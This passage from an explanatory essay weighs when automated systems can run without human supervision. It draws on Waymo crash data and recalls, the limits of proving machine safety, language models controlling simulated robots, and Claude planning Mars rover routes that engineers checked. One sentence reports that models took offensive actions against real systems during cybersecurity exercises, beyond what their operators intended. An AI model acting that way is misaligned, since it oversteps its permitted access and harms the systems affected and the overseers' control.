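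By June 2026 the cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Driverless cars, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

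The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The cars had 64 crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police. People would have had about 203 at the human rate that Smart Cities Dive gives, 4.06 per million miles. Injury crashes were 81 percent lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The result for all reportable crashes varied by city, from 76 percent lower in Phoenix to 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

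Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their recent miles in California without a passenger, so a taxi ride can involve almost twice as much driving as the same trip in a private car. Even after doubling the rate to allow for this, injury crashes per trip would be about 64 percent lower. Deaths are harder to assess because the United States has only a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles of average driving would include only three or four.

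The comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later barred Waymo's taxis from freeways, in November 2026, as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that three cars had driven into closed construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car that was holding back traffic. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over faults in handling closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The company knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault.

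The same month, the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo had already updated its software to stop its taxis from passing buses that were letting children on or off. Most of the reported incidents happened after that update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

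Mindell had warned that people on the spot notice things that designers find hard to foresee, and a policeman waving cars through a junction is a fair example. The failure involving a school bus is more worrying because school buses are not hard to foresee.

Still, his prediction about city driving looks wrong. Waymo operates in San Francisco, a very different setting from a campus, and its millions of rides suggest that many passengers are comfortable without a driver. It does need remote operators, but nobody has to approve or watch each turn. Partial automation, the middle of the scale, has also proved awkward for cars. IIHS warns that supervising it is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much, much as Bainbridge would have expected.

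### The argument from human error

The taxis' record supports a general argument against keeping people in control:

1. People cause many accidents.
2. Machines keep improving, and people do not.
3. Machines working alone will therefore become safer than people, and safer than machines that people supervise.
4. From then on, limits that keep people in control will cost lives.

The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin has made a public-health case of this kind for driverless cars, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025). Waymo estimated that its taxis prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days while driving 4 million miles a week, or about 46 crashes a year. A fleet five times the size would prevent about 228 a year if it had the same safety record, so delaying the expansion by a year would result in about 180 more such crashes.

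The first premise is true, but it leaves out the accidents people prevent. Suppose pilots cause six of an airline industry's ten accidents and prevent another 20 that the automation would have caused. Removing the pilots would raise the total from ten to 24. Nobody knows how many accidents pilots actually prevent, because small corrections rarely leave a record. The premise also applies better in some fields than in others. Averages for drivers include people who are drunk or drowsy, while airlines train their pilots, limit their hours and put two in a cockpit. Most of the best-documented deep-sea losses came from broken hardware.

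The second premise is partly right. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80 percent of the time rose by only eight points over a year, then from 25 to 43 percent in the next three months. People cannot improve that fast, though they get better through training and with help from machines such as the F-16's automatic pull-up. But a software update can also fail, as the school-bus fix seems to have done, and because an update reaches every car in a fleet at once, it can spread a fault as widely as an improvement.

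The third premise is plausible for many tasks and already holds for taxis on the streets where Waymo has collected its data. But it does not follow from the first two, because better machines can also make a supervised system safer. Whether the machine does better alone depends on what the supervisor adds, which differs between a bored driver and a trained crew.

The fourth premise depends on someone knowing that the machine has become safer. This is fairly easy to establish for a taxi fleet because human drivers crash so often. Under the 3/T rule, about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash would show that the fleet had a lower rate of such crashes than human drivers, and a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would cover that distance in less than four weeks. At an average of 15 miles per hour, the same fleet would need more than 200 years to accumulate the 3 billion hours required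 to show that an airliner system meets the limit for catastrophic failures.

Machines may improve much faster than anyone can confirm. Suppose a system fails at 40 percent of its tasks today and halves that rate every three months. It would reach one failure in a billion tasks in about seven years, but testers would need to run 3 billion tasks without a failure to confirm that rate. The argument from human error is therefore strongest where people do badly and failures are common enough to count. In safer operations, a better machine can prevent less harm, and proving that it is better takes longer.

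A safety record also comes too late to justify the first release. Waymo treats "safer than human drivers" and "safe enough" as separate claims. It bases the second claim on a safety case, a structured argument that it completes before its software goes on the road.

### Capable but hard to predict

Even when a machine can do many things, its operator may not be able to predict which tasks it will get right. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then tried the task in ten new scenes.

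The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Every time it tried, it played the right melody on a toy piano, added a number on an abacus and fitted a part onto a cart. But no model finished an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

A person who can fit a part onto a cart can nearly always load a washing machine, so a person's performance on a few tasks is a reasonable guide to the rest. This is not true of these models, so the 61 percent average is little help in predicting how one will perform on an operator's new task. Results for each task are more useful, because even a robot that always fails at laundry is predictable. But ten successes out of ten are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 percent.

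Language models also have weaknesses as robot controllers. *Robot-Use Agents* notes that they respond slowly and may be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most in safety-critical work, though its author expects these problems to be solvable. In earlier tests by Anthropic, models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but did better when they supervised a controller already trained for the job.

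Capable models can also act in ways their operators did not intend, as Anthropic found when models took offensive actions against real systems during cybersecurity exercises.

None of this settles how much freedom to give a purpose-built flight or undersea system. Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose models on varied household and factory jobs after a few practice attempts, whereas the drone collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu has one narrow job, and engineers can test it for years. Unintended actions are also a bigger danger for an agent with wide access to computers than for the network that followed jellyfish-like animals off California, which could change only its robot's depth. Neither a low score nor a perfect one on household jobs is therefore a reason to change the limits on purpose-built systems, because the tests did not cover the software those systems run.

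The results matter more if an operator wants to replace a narrow controller with a general model. Engineers could still pair such a model with a monitor and a backup, as they did with the AI on the X-62A.

### A language model plans a drive on Mars

Radio signals can take about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover in real time. For 28 years, human planners have studied the terrain and sent rovers a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had Claude, Anthropic's language model, choose the waypoints for two drives by the Perseverance rover.

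According to NASA, the model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path. Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

Engineers slightly changed the route, although NASA describes it as created without input from human planners. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that the engineers had ground-level images that the model had not seen. These showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers adjusted the route there. Sand is a serious hazard, since an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again. A simulation that relied only on the orbital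 data could have missed the same ripples. Perseverance also had its own, older navigation system to steer it around obstacles between waypoints.

The model only proposed a route, which people checked using better information than the model had and sent to the rover before it moved. Two short drives are too few to show how often the model would choose a dangerous route, but because people checked its routes, NASA did not need to know that rate before the drives.

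The drives fit Mindell's thesis better than the taxis do. The planners' job changed from drawing a route to checking one, and Anthropic, which sells the model, reports that the engineers expect the change to halve planning time. If planners stop drawing routes altogether, they may eventually get worse at spotting bad routes.

Mars missions also allow time for checking. The rovers' lead scientist once complained that a geologist on Mars could do in days what took the rovers years. According to The Space Review's *Our Robots, Ourselves*, Mindell replied that speed was hardly the reason to send people. The rocks will still be there after a delay, but a missile crew doesn't have an afternoon to test its next decision in a simulator.

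### Which limits could loosen

| Limit | What it mainly rests on | What better AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| An underwater robot searches along fixed lines | Weak judgement on board | It could search more freely, but repeat surveys would still need the same lines |
| One person supervises only a few drones | Human attention | Each drone could solve more problems before asking for help |
| Long voyages need a crew for repairs | Machines with poor hands | Robots could do the repairs, once they can manage laundry |
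| Learned software stays out of the most critical aircraft functions | Missing evidence | AI could help engineers find faults and write proofs |
| Two pilots stay on duty in the cruise | Missing evidence | Better monitoring could detect an ill or drowsy pilot |
| A commander decides what a weapon may attack, where and for how long | Responsibility | The commander could have better information |

Better AI could loosen the first three limits fairly directly, because they exist to make up for things machines or people do badly. The underwater robot's limit is the easiest to loosen first, since a wrong turn in open water usually wastes only ship time.

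More capable AI cannot easily make up for missing evidence of safety. AI can search a simulator for failures and write proofs far faster than a test team, but engineers must still check that the simulator and the proofs match the real aircraft. A more capable controller needs just as many test hours and may be harder to verify if it is also more complicated.

Responsibility does not always require a person at the controls. Waymo as a company is responsible for its taxis, and California could take them off the freeways without having to find a driver at fault. This works because the regulator can find out what the cars did and can stop them, whereas few outsiders can find out what an armed force did or stop it.

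A commander's duty to judge an attack, including whether the target is worth the expected harm, comes from law and policy, so a more accurate weapon would not remove it. But greater accuracy could change what she can reasonably approve. If a drone picked a wrong target once in 10,000 attacks instead of once in 20, she might let it search a larger area for longer.
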